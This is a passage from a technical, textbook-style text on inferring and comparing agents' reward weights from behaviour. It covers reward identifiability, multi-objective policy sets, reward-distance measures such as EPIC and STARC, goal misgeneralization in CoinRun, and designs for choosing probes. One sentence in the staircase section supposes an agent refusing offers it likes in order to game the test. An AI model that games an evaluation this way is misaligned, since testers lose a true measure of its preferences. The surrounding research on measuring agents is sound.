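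The number of environments the tester needs grows only in proportion to log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the largest error allowed. With 100 states and an error of at most 0.01, the tester needs about 20 environments: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and six for the gambles.

Few testers have that much control. Amin and Singh also consider a tester who can only put up walls in a maze. In their example, the agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, a little and pass through it whenever that adds no steps. Moving the walls shows that y has some value. Another arrangement shows that the agent prefers y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven, which gives the tester some idea of the ratio of their values.

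They also simulated agents on a 10 × 10 grid where one square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. They tried 100 mazes, and the best estimate from any single maze was off by more than 5 points on its least accurate square. To choose several mazes, they propose a greedy rule that picks, at each step, the maze guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions.

### Relying on a short list of features

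All these results allow a separate reward for every state or every state-action pair. A tester comparing trade-offs usually assumes instead that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. This leaves far fewer unknowns, but whether it removes the ambiguity depends on the features.

Suppose the tester knows that a robot cares only about steps spent in the yard and trips through the gate, where each entry counts +1 and each exit −1. E's weights are (1, 0) and F's are (0, 9). There are now only two unknown weights and two observed log odds, which sounds like enough. But every robot with

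(weight on steps) + (weight on entries)/9 = 1

has the same policy when γ = 0.9. One with weights (2, −9), which dislikes entering the yard, behaves exactly like F, which cares about nothing else. The tester can't tell how the robot trades off the two features, or even whether it counts entries as good or bad.

The tester can find both weights from one environment if the second feature is instead the number of times the robot moves in either direction. A dislike of moving makes the robot less likely to go to the yard and more likely to stay there. Suppose it goes to the yard 65% of the time from the depot and stays 84% of the time once there. With β = 1, the log odds are 0.63 and 1.63. Subtracting the second from the first and halving the result gives a weight of −0.5 on a move, and the other equations then give a weight of 1 on a step in the yard.

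Cao and colleagues' theorem explains the difference between the two cases. Two weight vectors lead to the same policy if the difference between their rewards can be written as v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) for some function v. Time in the yard and entries to it can be combined into this form, but time and moves can't. Behaviour therefore determines the weights on a list of features if no combination of the features has this form, except the one that gives them all a weight of zero. Features that always rise and fall together in the available options, like fuel and time on Shanghai's roads, cause trouble for the simpler reason that some combination of them is always zero or close to it.

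A second environment helps here too. Rolland and colleagues extended the rank condition to known features and applied it to a standard economic model of a firm deciding how much to invest. The firm's state is its capital and its productivity, with 20 levels of each. Productivity is exogenous, meaning it changes at random whatever the firm does, so an unrestricted reward function isn't identifiable. The rank with two environments was 552, short of the 799 required. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, they recovered the weights exactly, as 1, 1 and −1.

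Another common restriction is to assume that the reward depends on the state and not on the action. Cao and colleagues show that one environment is then often enough, as it is for the depot and the yard. Behaviour can sometimes show that the assumption is false. In this example, the assumption implies that the log odds of going to the yard equal the log odds of staying there, which isn't true of the robot with rates of 65% and 84%. But the two are equal for F, even though its reward does depend on the action, so a tester who made this assumption would see no sign of the error and would report that F likes being in the yard.

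### Which ambiguities matter somewhere new

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask when the remaining ambiguity does harm. They let the reward depend on the state, the action and the next state, so F and G can be written as different reward functions. For noisily optimal agents, they prove that the policy determines the reward function up to two kinds of change. One is potential shaping. The other, S′-redistribution, changes the rewards for particular outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. F and G differ by an S′-redistribution, because an attempt to pass through the gate had no chance of failing while the gate worked.

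In the original environment, all the reward functions that fit a noisy agent rank every possible policy in the same order, so the tester can use any of them to judge how well another agent's policy would serve this agent there. An agent that never makes mistakes reveals less. For example, two robots that always take the rough track have identical policies, even if one's second choice is the main road and the other's is the paved track.

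There are no such guarantees in a new environment. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in where actions lead, however slight, at least two of the reward functions that fit the old behaviour are as different as their measure allows (the next section explains such measures). The same is true after any change in γ, unless the agent's actions don't affect where it goes.

One of their examples is a grid with slippery ground, where an agent that tries to go right is equally likely to move right, up and right, or down and right. The other directions work in the same way. One reward function might give 1 point for each of those three moves. Another might take away 1 point for moving straight right but give 2 points for each diagonal. Both give an average of 1 point for trying to go right. If the rewards for moves to the left are the same with the signs reversed, the two functions give the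 same average reward for each of the four actions. Once the ground dries and the agent goes exactly where it aims, the first function rewards going right more than going left, and the second does the opposite.

A change this small can have such an effect because very large rewards may almost cancel. Suppose a robot gains 101 points for every step it begins in the yard, loses 900 for driving in and gains 900 for driving out. These weights satisfy the equation above, so at γ = 0.9 it chooses the yard 71% of the time, like E. At γ = 0.89 the loss for driving in outweighs the discounted gains that follow, and the robot drives into the yard about once in 9,000 chances.

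Few testers would take that robot seriously, which is a reason not to read too much into the theorems, since they describe the worst case over all possible reward functions. A tester who can justify a limit on the size of the rewards, or a short list of features, can rule out many of the reward functions that make the worst case so bad. But the agent's behaviour in the original environment can't provide that justification, because it fits the strange robot as well as it fits E.

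Predicting behaviour in a particular new environment can also be much easier than identifying the reward function. Rolland and colleagues prove that observations in two environments are enough to predict a noisily optimal agent's policy in a third if and only if observing the agent in the third would rule out no further reward functions. They tested this on a grid where wind pushed the agent. The agent could not affect the wind, so the reward function was never identifiable. But after they had observed agents under four wind patterns, further patterns added no information, and the reward function they had recovered produced the right policy under a new pattern. In the investment model, observations from two environments with mild productivity shocks were enough to predict what the firm would do when the shocks were at least 15 times as large.

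## How much behaviour changes when the weights change

Two agents with different weights choose differently only when the difference changes which option comes out best. A large difference can therefore have no effect on what they do, while a much smaller one can change their behaviour completely. A tester needs to know how often a given difference would show in the agents' choices, and how much worse the outcome would be when it did.

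### Regions of weights with the same behaviour

*Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008) gives the example of guinea pigs in a familiar maze with four stashes of food. Stash 1 holds one unit of hay, stash 2 holds one unit of carrot, stash 3 holds 0.6 units of each, and stash 4 holds 0.7 units of hay and 0.4 units of carrot. Each guinea pig can eat only one stash per run. Each guinea pig's weights on hay and carrot add to 1, and the table shows what each stash is worth to five of them.

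| Weight on hay | Stash 1 | Stash 2 | Stash 3 | Stash 4 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 2 |
| 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 3 |
| 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 3 |
| 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 1 |

The best choice switches at weights of 0.4 and 0.6. The guinea pigs with weights of 0.41 and 0.59 go to the same stash, although one would give up about twice as much carrot for a unit of hay as the other. Those with weights of 0.59 and 0.61 go to different stashes, although their trade-off ratios differ by only 9%. Stash 4 is never the best choice.

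The same thing happens with sequences of actions. A robot leaving the depot switches from the rough track to the main road at one such border, a ratio of 6.67 minutes per unit of damage.

### Why the best score changes smoothly

A policy's score is w · Φ, where w lists the weights and Φ lists the total of each feature that the policy collects. If we keep the policy fixed and vary the weights, the score follows a straight line. The best score available to an agent is the highest of these lines at its weights, so its graph is made of straight pieces (piecewise linear) and bends only upwards (convex). *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes this upper surface, and *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves both properties for the optimal value of every state.

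For the guinea pigs, the best score falls from 1 to 0.6 as the weight on hay rises from 0 to 0.4. It stays at 0.6 until the weight reaches 0.6, then climbs back to 1. The graph has corners where the behaviour switches, but no jumps, so a guinea pig just past a corner loses very little by behaving as if it were on the other side. The one with a weight of 0.61 would lose only 0.01 by going to stash 3.

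Convexity also means that if we raise the weight on one feature and leave the others alone, an agent that never makes mistakes won't collect less of that feature.

The regions are also convex. Van Moffaert, Brys and Nowé point out in *Efficient Weight Space Search in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that a policy optimal at two weight vectors is also optimal at every weight vector on the line between them. Each policy's score changes linearly along that line, so another policy that scored higher partway along would also have to score higher at one of the ends.

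### Computing the regions

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, agents have several kinds of reward. Researchers often don't know in advance how much weight each reward should get, so they look for a *convex coverage set*, a set of policies that includes a best one for every possible weight vector. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) distinguishes this set from the set of all policies that are best for some weights, which can include several equally good policies where the coverage set needs only one.

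Barrett and Narayanan find these policies by modifying value iteration, a standard method that works backwards from later rewards to earlier choices. At each step, their version keeps every list of feature totals that could be best for some weights, while the standard method keeps only the best score.

At the yard, the rough track gives (10, 1), meaning 10 minutes saved and one unit of damage, and the paved track gives (2, 0). Either could be best, depending on the weights, so the algorithm keeps both. To step back to the depot, it multiplies both pairs by the discount factor of 0.9 and subtracts the 3 minutes lost in the lane, which gives (6, 0.9) and (−1.2, 0). It then adds the main road's (0, 0) to the list. If saving time is good, the main road always beats the paved track, so the algorithm discards the paved track. The two remaining routes score the same when the ratio of the damage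 weight to the time weight is 6/0.9, or about 6.67.

Barrett and Narayanan tried the algorithm on a simulated agent that collects two kinds of resource and carries them home. The agent can save time by crossing two enemy squares, but it has a 10% chance of being attacked on each one, and if attacked it loses everything it is carrying. Six policies were enough for every combination of weights that counted resources as good and attacks as bad. One fetched both resources and went through both enemy squares, while another went straight to the second resource and avoided the enemies.

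In the worst case, every policy is best for some set of weights, and a grid of 100 squares with four actions has about 10⁶⁰ policies. To keep the problem manageable, Barrett and Narayanan suggest using few features or limiting the weights to plausible values.

Van Moffaert and colleagues search the weights instead. With two features, their method starts by finding the best policy when all the weight is on one feature and the best when it is all on the other. If the two policies collect the same totals, the search can stop. Otherwise it tries the midpoint, then repeats the process in each half whose ends still differ. They used it on a game in which a submarine trades off time against the value of ten treasures. Ten policies were optimal for some weights, but one covered a large part of the range and the others covered only narrow strips. Two submarines with randomly chosen weights would therefore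 often behave identically.

### Sensitivity of a noisy choice

A noisy agent's behaviour changes gradually instead of jumping. In the logit model, the probability of choosing option 1 is P = 1/(1 + exp(−u)), where u = βw · Δ and Δ is the difference in features. Differentiating with respect to u gives

dP/du = exp(−u) / (1 + exp(−u))² = P(1 − P)

Since u changes by βΔ per unit change in the weights, the chain rule gives

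∂P/∂w = βP(1 − P)Δ

The term P(1 − P) is largest, at 0.25, when P is one half, and it shrinks towards zero as either option becomes nearly certain. Behaviour is therefore most sensitive to the weights when the agent is close to indifferent. The table shows how A's behaviour changes if its weight on damage goes from −4 to −4.1, with β = 1 and shortcuts that do one unit of damage.

| Minutes saved | Chance that A takes the shortcut | Change |
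|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | −2.5 percentage points |
| 5 | 73% | −2.0 percentage points |
| 10 | 99.8% | −0.03 percentage points |

The effect depends on the size of the offer too. A is also indifferent to a shortcut that saves 40 minutes and does ten units of damage, but the same change in weight would lower A's chance of taking it by 23 percentage points.

Greater consistency makes behaviour more sensitive to the weights near the indifference point and less sensitive elsewhere. If β were 10, sensitivity would be ten times as high for the four-minute shortcut but would fall by a factor of more than 400 for the five-minute one. As β grows further, the curve approaches the sudden jump of an agent that never makes mistakes.

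### Sensitivity over many steps

In the maximum-entropy model, the probability of a route is proportional to exp(βw · Φ(route)). Differentiating gives

∂P(route)/∂w = βP(route) × (Φ(route) − average Φ)

where the average is over all routes, weighted by their probabilities. Putting more weight on a feature makes a route more likely if the route has more of that feature than average. With only two routes, the formula reduces to the one for a single choice.

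At β = 1, A takes the rough track 89% of the time and B takes it 36% of the time. If each robot's weight on damage became 0.1 more negative, A would take the rough track about 0.9 percentage points less often and B about 2.1 points less often. B's rate would fall more because it starts closer to 50%.

When actions have chance outcomes, the tester can use a similar formula for each action:

∂π(a|s)/∂w = βπ(a|s) × (Φ(s, a) − average Φ in state s)

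Here π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and Φ(s, a) is the expected total of each feature after that action, including the effects of the agent's later mistakes. Changing the weights also changes the agent's later choices. But under this model those choices already balance reward and variety as well as possible, so changing them slightly has no first-order effect on the value of the earlier action.

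In a small environment, the tester can find Φ(s, a) exactly by solving one set of linear equations per feature. In a large one, the tester can simulate the agent many times and average the totals. The tester can also compute the policy twice, with slightly different weights, and compare the results. This comparison doesn't work for an agent that never makes mistakes, because the two policies will be identical unless the weights are on opposite sides of a border. For such an agent, the tester should find the borders instead.

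### How often agents disagree and what it costs

Sensitivity measures how much choices change when the weights change, and *regret* measures how much that change matters. Regret is the value lost, by one agent's standards, from following another agent's policy.

Suppose A and B make no mistakes, and each shortcut does one unit of damage and saves between 0 and 20 minutes, with every value equally likely. They disagree when the shortcut saves between 4 and 7 minutes, which happens 15% of the time. In those cases, B would refuse a shortcut worth between 0 and 3 minutes to A, or 1.5 on average. If B decides for A, A's regret is therefore 0.15 × 1.5 = 0.225 minutes per decision. A would gain an average of 6.4 minutes per decision by deciding for itself, so it loses about 3.5% of that gain when B decides.

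More generally, if the robots' ratios differ by g minutes, they disagree in g/20 of cases and the regret is g²/40 minutes per decision. Halving the gap halves the rate of disagreement but cuts the regret to a quarter, because the remaining disagreements involve options that are closer in value.

The mix of offers can make the rate and the cost come apart entirely.

| Shortcuts on offer | How often A and B disagree | A's average loss if B decides (minutes) |
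|---|---|---|
| Save 0 to 20 minutes, one unit of damage | 15% | 0.225 |
| Save 10 to 20 minutes, one unit of damage | Never | 0 |
| All save 4.1 minutes, one unit of damage | Always | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 saves 600 minutes with 100 units of damage; the rest save 10 to 20 with one unit | 0.1% | 0.2 |

In the last row, the rare shortcut is worth 200 minutes to A, but B refuses it. A tester who watched a hundred decisions would probably see no disagreement, although the expected loss is nearly as high as in the first row.

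Counting disagreements is also misleading if the robots are noisy. With β = 1 and the offers in the first row, A would disagree with an exact copy of itself about 10% of the time and with B about 16% of the time, so most of the disagreements with B would have happened even if the two had the same weights.

### Distances between reward functions

Regret depends on the environment the agents act in. A tester who doesn't yet know the environment may want one number for how far apart two reward functions are. Subtracting one set of rewards from the other is a poor measure, because rescaling and potential shaping change the rewards without changing the best policy.

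Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a measure called the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. To remove shaping, they adjust the reward for moving from state s to state s′ as follows:

adjusted reward = reward + γ × (average reward for leaving s′) − (average reward for leaving s) − γ × (average reward overall)

The extra terms are averages over randomly drawn actions and next states, whether or not the environment allows those moves. Raising a state's potential makes it more rewarding to enter and less rewarding to leave, and the extra terms cancel both effects. Robots E and F from the last section, whose rewards differ only by shaping when γ = 0.9, have identical rewards once these terms are added.

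| Move | E's reward | F's reward | E's adjusted reward | F's adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in depot | 0 | 0 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Depot to yard | 0 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Stay in yard | 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Yard to depot | 1 | −9 | −0.45 | −0.45 |

EPIC removes the scale by using the correlation ρ between the two sets of adjusted rewards. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. It therefore doesn't reflect how strongly an agent is motivated. At γ = 0.5, F's adjusted rewards are nine times E's, so the distance is 0. But at β = 1, F goes from the depot to the yard 99% of the time and E only 62%.

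Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from following the other reward function's optimal policy is at most

16K × (size of the rewards) × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

K is larger when the moves used to compute the distance are less like the ones the agents make. The bound holds even in environments the tester hasn't seen, provided those moves cover everything the agents do there. But it can be very loose. If all combinations of state, action and next state count equally in the distance, a distance of 0.01 guarantees only that E's regret is below about 9 points, and E can never collect more than 10.

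A large difference between rewards does not guarantee high regret. Gleave and colleagues point out that if every action leads to a random state, all policies do equally well, so the regret is zero however different the rewards are.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, get bounds in both directions by fixing the environment. Their STARC measures (short for Standardised Reward Comparison) also remove S′-redistribution, the kind of change that separates F from G. One version replaces each reward with

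expected reward − V(s) + γ × (expected V of the next state)

where V is the value of each state under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. It then rescales the results and measures how far apart they are. The distance is zero only if the two reward functions rank all policies in that environment in the same order.

Skalse and colleagues define the worst case as the largest loss to the first agent from switching to a policy that the second agent likes at least as much as the old one. They measure this loss as a share of the gap between the first agent's best and worst possible scores. For any STARC distance d, the loss is between L × d and U × d, where L and U are positive constants for that environment. They show that EPIC allows no such bounds. EPIC's own bound depends on the size of the rewards, which can be very large even when the best and worst policies score almost the same.

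Two agents can have a positive STARC distance and never act differently. On a STARC measure scaled from 0 to 1, robots A and B are 0.16 apart when shortcuts save between 0 and 20 minutes. When shortcuts save between 10 and 20 minutes, the distance is 0.04, although the robots always make the same choice. They would still rank some bad policies differently. A would prefer a helper that refused every shortcut saving 15 to 16 minutes to one that refused every shortcut saving 10 to 12, and B would prefer the reverse.

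### How the measures performed

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze, using reward functions learned from data. Two had EPIC distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward, and agents trained on them scored −5.5 and −5.6, close to the −5.2 of an agent trained on the true reward. Two others had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their agents scored −27 and −31. Small distances still went with good scores, and large distances with bad scores, after the researchers moved the maze's wall.

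A reward function designed to fool EPIC matched the true one except for a large reward near a spot that agents rarely visit. The EPIC distance between the two was only 0.02 when computed from random movements, but an agent trained on the designed reward scored −30. Mixing in an expert's movements, which often got past the wall, raised the distance to 0.40. A tester comparing two agents could likewise underestimate how much their rewards differ if the data leave out the states where they differ.

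In 2022 Blake Wulfe and colleagues introduced the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which relies more on moves that the environment allows. They did not prove a bound on regret for it. Skalse and colleagues compared DARD with EPIC and STARC on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC measure that used the same distance formula.

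These correlations depend heavily on how the rewards are scaled and how distance is measured. With different choices for both, the correlation for EPIC's adjusted rewards fell to 0.052. In a simulated robot arm, estimating STARC from samples gave a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent reward functions, when the true distance was 0. A reward function with the opposite sign had an estimated distance of 1.71, so the estimates still ranked the rewards sensibly, but a tester couldn't have used them to show that two agents agree.

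All these methods work less well when the data contain few of the possible moves. A robot on a 10 × 10 grid that can only step to neighbouring squares can make fewer than 400 different moves, while EPIC's averages require at least 10,000. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, illustrated the problem with eight states and rewards that were identical apart from random shaping. With every move in the data, EPIC's adjustment always gave the same result for a given move. The standard deviation of the results was 2.8 with a third of the moves missing and 7.4 with 77% missing.

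Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), adds further averages based on the states that follow each other in the data. They prove that if the data contain nearly all the moves that follow the environment's normal course, the largest possible error from leftover shaping is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's.

Nyanhongo and colleagues also tried to tell agents apart by their reward functions, most of which they had inferred from the agents' behaviour. They matched each reward function to the nearest ones from known agents. Matching with SRRD was significantly more accurate than with EPIC in 22 of 28 combinations of task and reward type, and than with DARD in 24. The gain was often small. In the combat game *StarCraft II*, with rewards from maximum-entropy inference, accuracy was 74.8% with SRRD, 74.1% with EPIC and 72.3% with no adjustment for shaping. They didn't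 test STARC, because computing its state values can take as long as training an agent.

### Using the measures on real agents

A tester needs the reward functions to calculate any of these distances. In *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) consider these distances particularly suitable when a dataset includes the true rewards, as it might when researchers are checking a learned reward function. A tester who has only watched two agents has to infer both reward functions first, and any errors in the inference will affect the distance. For example, Ng and Russell's rule for choosing a reward function can make two nearly identical robots look very different.

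The distance between the estimates is still useful if the tester can put an upper limit on those errors. These distances obey the triangle inequality, so the distance between the agents' real reward functions is at most the distance between the estimates plus the two errors. If the estimates are 0.05 apart and each is within 0.1 of the truth, the real reward functions are at most 0.25 apart. But the tester often can't get such a limit from behaviour in one environment, because very different reward functions may fit that behaviour equally well.

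A tester who knows the features and the offers the agents will face can more simply calculate the regret from the range of plausible ratios. In the long test of A and D, the 90% interval for D's ratio was 0.97 to 1.13 times A's. If A's ratio is 4, the two ratios differ by at most about half a minute per unit of damage. With shortcuts that save from 0 to 20 minutes, A's regret from letting D decide would be at most about 0.007 minutes per decision, or less than half a second.

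## Choosing scenarios that separate two sets of weights

The long test of A and D worked because its three- and five-minute shortcuts were close to both robots' indifference points. The same number of ten-minute shortcuts would have revealed very little.

A *probe* is any choice or task that a tester gives an agent to learn about its weights. A *counterfactual scenario* is a probe that the tester makes by changing some details of a situation and keeping the rest fixed. It is informative if the rival weights predict different choices in the new situation and nothing else that changed could explain the difference.

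The second condition is easy to break. Suppose A and B both take a shortcut through a park that saves ten minutes. The tester then offers one that saves five, but it runs through a dark alley. If B refuses, it might be because five minutes doesn't justify the damage, or because the alley is dark. It would be better to keep the park and reduce traffic on the main road, so that the same shortcut saves only five minutes.

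### Moving the coin

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on it, rewarding them only for getting the coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, so an agent that learned to go right did as well as one that learned to go to the coin.

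The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. If it had died or got stuck, incompetence could have explained the missed coins.

An agent running to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the researchers also worked out how often an agent would collect a coin it couldn't see. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), shows why testers need this kind of comparison. Its standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the gap may have arisen because the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than because it cared about coins.

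Moving the coin didn't settle what the agent was after, because it might have been heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, so "move right" fits its behaviour and "move to the wall" doesn't. (The part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so a tester who looked only at those estimates would have picked the wrong goal.)

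In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. They then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those where the red line was in the way, so colour counted for more than shape.

Small differences in training can produce agents that look the same on ordinary levels and that only a probe like this would separate. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to go for it when it was moved. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that if the coin could be anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training, the agent went for it wherever it was.

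None of these experiments measured a trade-off ratio. An agent might value both the coin and progress to the right. To find out how much of one it would give up for the other, a tester would have to vary how far out of the agent's way the coin was.

### How much one choice reveals

Suppose a tester knows that a robot is either A or B, and that β = 1. Seeing the robot take a five-minute shortcut, which A does 73% of the time and B 12%, multiplies the odds that it is A by 0.73/0.12, or about 6.1. Seeing it refuse multiplies those odds by 0.27/0.88, or about 0.31.

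Taking logarithms turns these factors into amounts that add up from one choice to the next. If the robot really is A, the average amount per offer is

0.73 × ln(0.73/0.12) + 0.27 × ln(0.27/0.88) ≈ 1.0

This average is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from A to B. With natural logarithms, it is measured in *nats*, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. To get from even odds to 100 to 1, the tester needs ln 100, or about 4.6, nats.

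| Shortcut | A takes it | B takes it | Nats per offer if the robot is A | Nats per offer if it is B | Offers needed for 4.6 nats if it is A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes, 1 damage | 27% | 2% | 0.51 | 0.24 | 9 |
| 5 minutes, 1 damage | 73% | 12% | 1.01 | 0.83 | 5 |
| 10 minutes, 1 damage | 99.8% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 0.10 | 120 |
| 10 minutes, 2 damage | 88% | 2% | 3.18 | 2.00 | 2 |

On average, five offers of the five-minute shortcut give about as much evidence as 120 of the ten-minute one, though an unlucky run of choices would take longer. The ten-minute shortcut is more useful if the robot is B than if it is A, because B sometimes refuses it and A hardly ever does.

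The last row has the same exchange rate as the five-minute shortcut, 5 minutes per unit of damage, but doubles both the time and the damage. This doubles the gap between the options for both robots, which makes their choices more predictable and gives three times as much information. It only works if β stays the same as the stakes rise, which a tester should check.

### A ladder of exchange rates

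Usually the tester doesn't have two candidates and a known β. A robot with a ratio of 4.5 and β = 2 also takes the five-minute shortcut 73% of the time, so no number of five-minute offers could distinguish it from A. To find an unknown ratio, the tester can offer a range of exchange rates and look for the rate at which the robot switches from refusing to accepting.

| Minutes saved per unit of damage | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
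|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A takes it | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |
| B takes it | 0.7% | 5% | 27% | 73% | 95% |

A's rate crosses 50% at 4 minutes, and B's crosses it between 6 and 8. The more consistent a robot is, the faster its rate rises around the crossing, so a ladder lets us estimate the ratio separately from β.

If the robot never makes mistakes, the quickest method is to halve the range of possible ratios with each offer. Starting from a range of 0 to 20 minutes, a noise-free A would accept 10, accept 5, refuse 2.5, refuse 3.75 and accept 4.375, which puts its ratio between 3.75 and 4.375 after five offers. With noise at β = 1, A refuses the five-minute shortcut 27% of the time, and the search would then stay between 5 and 10 and miss the true ratio of 4.

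In a *staircase*, the tester offers a minute less after each acceptance and a minute more after each refusal. This keeps the offers near the indifference point and lets the test recover from mistakes. But an agent that notices the pattern can refuse offers it likes in order to get better ones. Fixing the offers in advance and shuffling them avoids this, but wastes some offers.

A ladder measures one ratio at a time, and the tester needs a plausible range for that ratio to build it. The rungs need to be closer together than the difference the tester cares about, unless a fitted curve can estimate the values between them.

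### Varying several features at once

A *factorial design* combines every level of each feature with every level of the others. With four levels each of minutes, damage and noise, there are 64 possible shortcuts. The features vary independently, which avoids the problem on Shanghai's roads, where fuel and time were correlated. But the design grows quickly, and two more features with four levels each would make 1,024 shortcuts. In many pairs, one shortcut would be so much better than the other that both agents would choose it even if their weights differed.

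Political scientists use *conjoint* surveys to study views on subjects such as election candidates. They usually generate the options at random instead of showing every combination. They often report the *average marginal component effect* (AMCE), which de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai describe as the causal effect of one attribute, averaged over the remaining attributes.

The average marginal component effect (AMCE) can mislead a tester who wants to compare two agents. *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* (Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley, 2019) explains that each effect is relative to a reference level that the researcher chooses. Suppose two robots choose between randomly generated shortcuts, each of which goes through a park, a market or a tunnel. The difference between the robots' AMCEs for the market can change depending on whether the researcher uses the park or the tunnel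 as the reference level.

| How often the robot picks a shortcut of this kind | Park | Market | Tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Robot 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Both robots pick markets half the time, but the comparison between them changes with the reference level. With the park as the reference, the effect of a market is −10 percentage points for Robot 1 and 0 for Robot 2, so Robot 1 seems to like markets less than Robot 2 does. With the tunnel as the reference, the effects are +10 and 0, so Robot 1 seems to like them more. Leeper and colleagues found this problem in published studies, and warn that the sign, size and significance of such differences can all be arbitrary.

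They recommend reporting the percentages in the table, known as *marginal means*, and using an overall F-test to check whether the groups differ at all. The test compares a model in which the groups have the same effects with one in which the effects can differ, so the choice of reference level doesn't affect the result.

Marginal means can differ between two robots with the same ratios, because the noisier robot's percentages will be closer to 50%. The averaging can also hide a real difference. Suppose a tester compares shortcuts that do one unit of damage with otherwise identical ones that do none, offering each against the main road.

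| Minutes the shortcut saves | Effect of damage on A's acceptance (points) | Effect on B's acceptance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −68 | −73 |
| 5 | −26 | −87 |
| 10 | −0.2 | −5 |

If half the shortcuts save 1 minute and half save 10, the average effects are −34 and −39 points, so the robots look nearly the same. A five-minute shortcut would have revealed a large difference between them. *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* defends the AMCE for studying elections, where a researcher may want an average over many voters and candidates. But a tester comparing trade-offs should fit weights to the conjoint data and compare their ratios.

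### Planning against the best rival explanation

Statisticians have a method for designing experiments to tell two models apart. Dette, Melas and Shpilev (2012), in *T-optimal designs for discrimination between two polynomial models*, credit it to a 1975 paper by Atkinson and Fedorov. The experimenter assumes that one model is true and lets the rival model adjust its parameters to fit as well as it can. The best design is the one that leaves the rival with the worst fit:

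maximise over designs [ minimum over the rival's parameters of the average (true model's prediction − rival's prediction)² ]

For choices, we can measure information in nats instead of using the squared difference. Suppose A is the true model, and the rival is any robot with B's ratio of 7, however noisy. The five-minute shortcut is then less useful, because a robot with a ratio of 7 and β close to zero would take it about half the time, which isn't very far from A's 73%. The information falls from 1.01 nats per offer to 0.11.

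Now suppose half the offers are ten-minute shortcuts. A robot noisy enough to take half of the five-minute shortcuts would also refuse many ten-minute ones, which A almost never does. The closest rival has a β of about 0.35, and the information rises to 0.31 nats per offer. The ten-minute offers were almost useless by themselves for telling A from B, but they are valuable when β is unknown because they rule out noise alone as the explanation for the robot's choices.

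The method's drawback is that the tester has to specify the true model before running the experiment meant to find it. A design that is ideal if the robot's ratio is 4 may be poor if the ratio is 12. Testers usually handle this by running a small pilot first or by choosing each question based on the answers so far.

### Active queries

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, took the second approach. They asked people to compare two possible trajectories for a car, and chose each pair so that the answer would rule out as much as possible of the remaining volume of weight vectors. In their driving simulations, this method found the right weights faster than asking about unselected pairs.

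When answers are noisy, *volume removal* gives each question the score

1 − (chance of answer 1)² − (chance of answer 2)²

where each chance is an average over the weights that are still possible. The score is highest, at 0.5, when the tester can't predict the answer at all. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, pointed out an awkward consequence. If the two options are identical, the answer is a coin toss, so the question gets the highest possible score although the answer reveals nothing. They argue that volume removal works in practice only because the computer's search usually settles on some other question.

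They proposed choosing the question with the highest *information gain* instead:

(uncertainty about the answer) − (average uncertainty about the answer if the weights were known)

Entropy measures uncertainty, and is zero when the answer is certain and highest when both answers are equally likely. The subtraction removes uncertainty caused by the agent's own noise. The table shows both scores for a tester who starts with even odds between A and B.

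| Choice | Volume removal | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The same route twice | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 minutes, 1 damage, or the main road | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 10 minutes, 1 damage, or the main road | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 10 minutes, 2 damage, or the main road | 0.49 | 0.46 |

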